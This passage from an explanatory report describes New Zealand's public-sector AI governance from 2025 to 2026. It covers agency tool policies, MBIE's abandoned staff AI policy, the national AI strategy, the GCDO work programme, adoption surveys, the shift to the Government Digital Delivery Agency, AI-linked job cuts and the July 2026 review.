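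Agencies also differ on which tools they allow. The Ministry for Regulation's *OIA Response Approved AI tools use policies and risk assessments* (2025) lists five, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. MBIE has allowed only Microsoft's Copilot products, citing their security and privacy features. The Public Service Commission does not normally block public tools, according to its *Information request regarding the government's use of artificial intelligence* (2025), but staff need explicit approval to use them for work.

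The Ministry for the Environment loosened one of its limits in August 2025 by allowing staff to use Copilot with material marked IN-CONFIDENCE, the classification below SENSITIVE (*Extract of Intranet guidance on AI use*, 2025). Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy* is more explicit about Māori data than the central guidance, stating that staff should engage with Treaty partners whenever a use involves Māori data or interests.

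Agencies seem to have done less about registers, even though the GCDO "strongly" recommends them. Michael Baker, a public health professor, wanted a register covering every agency. He told RNZ (2025) that it would let the public ask agencies to show that their systems meet reasonable standards. The GCDO has promised a central register by 2027. The Government Digital Delivery Agency took over the GCDO's work in April 2026. It does not yet have a list of the GenAI and automated decision tools in use, according to the Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding public sector AI tools and data use guidance* (2026).

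In the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 70 agencies reported 272 current or planned uses, of which 55 were in operation.

Agencies have responded very differently to requests for lists of their AI systems. Health New Zealand has a register but withheld it on commercial grounds. The Social Investment Agency's *AI use at SIA* (2026) answers a request for a list of its systems. Whaikaha, the Ministry of Disabled People, released an itemised table, *Request regarding planned use of AI* (2026), which describes assistants that draft weekly reports, prepare employment letters and proofread documents, and gives the approval status of each. A small agency can evidently produce something quite close to the register that the GCDO wants, though Whaikaha released its table only when asked.

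### MBIE's abandoned policy

MBIE leads the national AI strategy, but it gave up on an AI policy for its own staff. Pennington (2026) reports in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that around May 2025, about when MBIE switched on Copilot, a new internal AI council told the ministry to write one. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, prepared the policy. MBIE consulted staff from December to late January and received almost 90 submissions. Staff and their union, the Public Service Association, raised concerns about how the ministry would assess risks and approve uses, what training it would offer, and "the lack of consideration" of Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty.

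MBIE stopped work on the policy in March 2026 without telling staff. It said it wanted to "normalise" AI use and manage it through existing technology oversight. The GCDO's advice partly supports this, since its security section recommends treating GenAI like other software. MBIE also had staff guidance on Copilot Chat, drafted in line with its acceptable-use policy for IT. But the GCDO also wants agencies to have clear policies on when staff can and cannot use GenAI, and to publish them. General IT rules are unlikely to settle the concerns about Māori data.

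In the same month, MBIE and Victoria University tested Copilot with seven people on replies to letters to ministers. Pennington reports that the tool saved time but made things up, sometimes struck the wrong tone and strayed outside the minister's portfolio. Most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor edits, which the assessors thought increased the risk of errors. They relied on MBIE's later review step to catch what the drafters missed. The guidance has the same weakness, because so much of it depends on people checking AI output carefully.

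The assessors still recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within one to two years, and considering it for briefings and drafts of Cabinet papers. They also suggested that new staff work without AI for their first six months so they learn the job. The union's national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, said MBIE had not told the union about the trial or involved it in any plans to expand. MBIE told Pennington in December that the recommendations were not its own and did not say whether it had accepted them. By then it was testing AI agents, which can carry out several steps by themselves, on the same kind of letters.

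## The national AI strategy of July 2025 and the push for faster adoption

New Zealand launched its first national AI strategy on 8 July 2025, just over five months after the Framework. MBIE wrote it, and the minister of science, innovation and technology, Shane Reti, signed the foreword. Reti noted in MBIE's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that every other OECD country had already published one.

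The strategy is written for businesses. Its cover carries the line "Accelerating Private Sector AI Adoption and Innovation", and Reti tells firms to "invest with confidence". MBIE argues that building large AI models costs too much for a small economy, so New Zealand should concentrate on using other people's models well. It cites an estimate by Microsoft, which sells AI, that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 68% of small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. In Australia, the comparable figure for firms not planning to adopt AI was 38%.

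MBIE responds to firms that worry about future rules with a "light-touch and principles-based" approach. The government will keep relying on existing law and amend it where AI creates new risks or where the law unnecessarily hinders AI. The light-touch approach was now official policy, though the formal decision of June 2024 had not used the term.

On the same day, MBIE published *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* for firms that find AI complicated or risky. It covers topics including cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property, and MBIE's *Artificial Intelligence strategy and business guidance now available* describes it as practical and voluntary. MBIE and the GCDO worked on their guidance side by side, so companies and agencies have separate documents with a similar purpose.

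Businesses liked the strategy, but RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025) quoted critics who called it a "dangerous path forward" and "worryingly light" on ethics. *New Zealand's AI strategy to drive economic growth* (Wilson, 2025) reported concern that the strategy does not mention the Treaty of Waitangi. MBIE did include a short case study on Māori cultural knowledge. It acknowledges the risk that companies will train models on that knowledge without consent, but offers no specific protection beyond existing guidance and a promise to explore the matter.

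### How the Framework fits with the strategy

The Government Chief Digital Officer's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, which lists the central AI policies, states that the Framework "sits within" the national strategy. Officials already described it this way in January 2025, before the strategy existed.

The strategy never names the Framework. Reti's foreword says the strategy complements Judith Collins's work on AI in the public sector, which suggests that the two are separate projects rather than one being part of the other. The strategy covers the public service only in a brief case study, a sentence on training and a general aim to lead by example. The case study reports that Collins was updating the public service work programme, and that MBIE officials had used AI to research and draft the strategy in line with the GCDO's generative AI guidance.

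Most of what the strategy and the Framework share, including the OECD principles and a reliance on existing law, comes from the Cabinet decision of June 2024. MBIE adds that adopting the principles requires no extra regulation. An agency that was following the Framework in June 2025 therefore did not have to change anything when the strategy came out in July. MBIE, which answered to Reti, owned the strategy, while the GCDO, which answered to Collins, owned the Framework. Agencies that wanted an actual plan had to wait for the work programme.

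### The work programme to 2027

The GCDO's plan for AI in the public service became news in January 2026, when Alvaro (2026), in *New Zealand unveils AI efficiency program for public service industry*, described it as a two-year strategy. Its stated aim is to "accelerate the uptake of AI" while modelling safe and responsible use. The Government Chief Digital Officer counts 15 initiatives in four focus areas:

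| Focus area | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Common use tools | A central hub for AI registers, standards and tools; a lab to develop AI that several agencies can reuse; a "sandbox" for safe trials; an annual survey |
| Safe and responsible AI | An assurance model and toolkit; standard safety and security certification |
| Customer and partnerships | AI categories in the government's online marketplace; an AI search assistant for Govt.nz; agreements with suppliers; international collaboration; a public service AI event |
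| AI workforce | Training for executives; training for practitioners; a marketplace of training suppliers; a community of practice |

Only two of the 15 are mainly about safety, although training and a place to run trials should also prevent some mistakes. Most of the programme is about getting agencies to use more AI, as the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* openly states. Even the agreements with suppliers are meant "to boost AI adoption".

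The work programme places the central register in a hub where agencies share resources to "drive AI usage". The GCDO has not said whether the public will have access. If the register is only internal, it would help a ministry that wants to copy another ministry's drafting assistant, but not someone who wants to know whether AI played a part in the decision on their benefit.

The assurance model could be the most important item on the list, because agencies mostly assess themselves under the current voluntary tools. The *AI assurance report*, Victoria University of Wellington's advice to the Department of Internal Affairs, set out the choices: whether the model should cover particular sectors or particular uses, what tests a system should have to pass, and who should carry them out. The work programme provides for "clear documentation" and "active assurance" but doesn't specify who will do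 the testing. If agencies test their own systems, the model will be little more than a better checklist.

It has also been slow. The NZ Herald reported in April 2025 that the model was in development. The Government Chief Digital Officer has not yet added it to the AI toolkit, so it does not seem to be public.

Training has gone better. In *AI Training To Boost Public Sector Productivity* (May 2025), Collins announced masterclasses for leaders and a second programme for other staff. Training was clearly needed, as only 12% of public servants in a survey by the Public Service Association (PSA) had received any in using AI at work. A free online course followed in August 2026. One of its four topics teaches staff to apply the Framework's principles to everyday tasks, according to the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *New training supports safe and practical use of AI*. This partly addresses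 the early complaint that the Framework neglected AI literacy.

The GCDO also appointed an AI Expert Advisory Panel on 30 June 2025, according to the law firm Buddle Findlay's *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy*. It has piloted the Govt.nz search assistant as well.

### How fast agencies are adopting AI

The annual survey is the main evidence on uptake. The 2025 total of 272 current or planned uses was two and a half times the 2024 figure. RNZ's *AI use in public service doubled since last year* (2025) reported this increase as a doubling.

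The two totals are not directly comparable because the Government Chief Digital Officer sent the 2025 survey to a wider range of organisations. Some of the extra uses may have already existed in 2024 at organisations that were not surveyed that year. The average number of uses per organisation rose by about a third, from 2.9 in 2024 to 3.9 in 2025. This comparison is also rough, because the mix of organisations changed and one agency may count as a single use what another counts as three. The number of uses in operation rose from 15 to 55, which is harder to explain by the survey's wider coverage alone.

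Fewer organisations replied to the 2026 survey (59, down from 70), but they reported 545 uses of AI. Among public service organisations, the number replying barely changed (44 in 2025 and 42 in 2026), while their reported uses rose from 207 to 432. So adoption, or at least planning for it, seems to have doubled in a year. The Government Chief Digital Officer puts 167 of the 545 uses in the operational phases, three times the 2025 figure.

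Most AI uses were meant to help staff with efficiency and back-office work, though more than half also supported public-facing services directly or indirectly. Organisations reported fewer problems with skills, security and privacy than before. They still had difficulty with public acceptance, the reliability of AI and data sovereignty, which training courses are unlikely to resolve.

### A new home for the GCDO

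While agencies were adding AI, ministers were centralising control of government technology. In August 2025 Cabinet agreed that the GCDO should lead decisions on digital investment and procurement across government, according to the Public Service Commission's *Driving down the cost of digital in government Implementation*. On 1 April 2026 the GCDO's functions moved from Internal Affairs to a new Government Digital Delivery Agency (GDDA) inside the Public Service Commission. The government expected to spend NZ$13 billion on public sector technology over five years. Ministers thought centralised buying could save up to 30% of that, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported.

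The Public Service Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, now leads the GDDA and holds the GCDO role, according to the introduction to Roche (2026), *The future state of digital public services for New Zealanders*. This puts a far more powerful official in charge of AI policy than when it was at Internal Affairs. The same official is responsible for safe AI and advises ministers on how to shrink the workforce.

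The centralisation may have made the AI guidance less optional than it looks. The *Digital investment and procurement principles* of the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) say agencies "must adhere" to the GCDO's standards, policy and guidance. Read literally, this could require agencies to follow the AI guidance whenever they buy an AI system. The GCDO does not appear to read it this way, since the Framework is still officially non-binding. A November 2026 circular sets out roles in digital investment and procurement, but it remains unclear whether "must" applies to the AI principles.

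### The job cuts and AI's part in them

On 19 May 2026 the government announced a target of 55,000 public servants by mid-2029, a cut that the finance minister, Nicola Willis, put at about 8,700 jobs. The public service had grown from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023. The public service minister, Paul Goldsmith, argued that it should grow "smarter, not simply larger", as Taylor (2026) reported in *Thousands of jobs to go, as Govt overhauls public service*. Willis criticised the service's "dangerously slow take-up" of digital and AI technologies.

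RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) examined 16 official documents behind the decision. In April, officials were working towards 60,000 staff by 2029 when Goldsmith told them to start from 55,000. They replied that this could worsen the risks to performance and advised allowing about two more years. Within days, Roche backed the 2029 date and told Goldsmith he was open to going lower. Roche wanted ministers to treat the cut as a minimum to capture the "full impact and value of AI", and he expected ministers and chief executives to accept more risk.

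Beyond payroll, Roche described a fragmented system that imposes "massive" costs on the economy, and argued that fewer agencies using common technology could deliver better services. Ministers had heard for years that agencies were duplicating each other's work. Earlier attempts to identify programmes to stop had achieved little, and a hard target is one way to force those choices.

RNZ found scores of pages on the case for cutting the public service to 60,000 or 55,000 staff, but little detailed modelling of the savings or of what the extra AI would cost. Much of one key paper on implementation was redacted, so some of that modelling may exist. The Commission had also warned that many back-office roles support frontline services indirectly, and that cutting them carelessly could slow the uptake of new technology. An agency that loses its privacy and IT staff first will find it harder to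 do the assessments that the AI guidance recommends.

The PSA objected to replacing staff with AI but welcomed tools that make them more productive. Its national secretary, Duane Leo, said in PSA's *Poll* (2026) that there was no evidence of any country using AI to replace public servants on this scale. A Talbot Mills poll for the union found that 53% of New Zealanders rejected the plan to use AI for some of the departing staff's work. The PSA released the poll on the day it launched a campaign to change the government, so the figure deserves some caution. Leo's point about evidence is harder to dismiss, and nothing in the papers RNZ described rebuts it.

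In September, the opposition Labour Party made a related complaint in *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), accusing the government of pushing AI while cutting jobs "without being upfront about accountability, human oversight or the long-term cost". Labour promised an Office of AI under a senior minister and clear standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect lives.

Others accepted faster adoption but wanted more openness. The Institute of Directors' *The next phase of public sector AI* suggested that larger agencies consider publishing a register of AI systems by the end of 2026, listing each system's senior owner, risk tier and assurance status. Agencies would use the Framework as their baseline and explain publicly how they apply it. This would cost little compared with the technology budget and would not slow agencies down much.

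### The review of July 2026

Soon after the GDDA began work, Roche gave three outsiders with experience in business and technology three weeks to review it. The Public Service Commission (2026) released their review on 2 July, and it reflected poorly on nearly everyone involved.

In *Delivering Digital Government*, Littlewood, Gray and Crockett concluded that the government had "AI activity rather than an AI strategy". They noted that only 20% of the uses reported in the 2025 survey were operational and that many duplicated one another. The national strategy set no timelines, milestones or measurable outcomes for AI in government. Some agencies were doing advanced work, but on a small scale and with overseas computing power. One large agency had to use AI tools in Australian data centres because its supplier did not think a single customer justified investing in New Zealand.

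The reviewers compared this with other countries. Singapore has made AI training compulsory for all 150,000 public servants. Australia's central digital agency has an AI branch of more than 20 people and agreements with the major AI companies. Suppliers told the reviewers that they saw no central guidance on AI in New Zealand. This is a strange complaint a year and a half after the Framework, and may be a sign that few people take notice of it. The reviewers do not mention the Framework either.

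Their evidence for moving faster is mixed. A British government tool sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses in two hours for £240, an impressive result on a narrow task. The best New Zealand example is Inland Revenue, which cut its administrative costs by NZ$500 million and now handles 99% of transactions digitally. But that took a programme of about NZ$1.5 billion over several years, with stable funding and strong in-house staff. The example supports investing heavily in technology before counting the savings much more strongly than it supports cutting thousands of jobs by a fixed date.

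Littlewood and colleagues also thought the centre of government was too cautious, since a failed project can end an official's career while a missed opportunity has no consequences for them. They are probably right about the incentives. But when an AI decision about someone's benefit is wrong, much of the harm falls on that person rather than the agency, and the reviewers say little about this. Their list of interviewees includes suppliers and the PSA but not the Privacy Commissioner or the Ombudsman.

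They recommended a smaller, more expert GDDA responsible for strategy, standards, assurance and major procurement, while other agencies run the projects. It would lead on AI strategy and ethics and offer independent assurance for digital projects. That could help with the stalled assurance model if the GDDA keeps enough people who know how to test AI.

### After the November 2026 election

The election of 7 November 2026 has not yet produced a government. The outgoing coalition, led by Christopher Luxon's National Party, won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to APA's *Rechte Regierung verliert Mehrheit in Neuseeland* (2026). Luxon is caretaker prime minister and negotiating with the centrist Opportunity Party. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. There is therefore no new policy on AI in the public service,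 and the target of 55,000 staff is still the one set by the outgoing government.

On 11 November the Public Service Commission proposed cutting the GDDA from 158 permanent roles to 113, according to PSA figures in NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026). Because 24 of the 158 roles were vacant, at least 21 people would lose their current jobs. The GDDA would stop running services such as Govt.nz, which is meant to host the AI search assistant, and would advise other agencies instead. This follows the July review fairly closely. The Commission would also close the unit for Māori digital matters and Crown relationships and spread its work across the organisation.

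Leo called the timing "highly inappropriate" because the Commission advises other agencies on restraint under a caretaker government. He also argued that the GDDA would lose experience it needs to lead the rest of the service. Consultation with staff closed on 2 December. The Commission does not expect the final structure to be in place until mid-April 2027, during the last year of the AI work programme.
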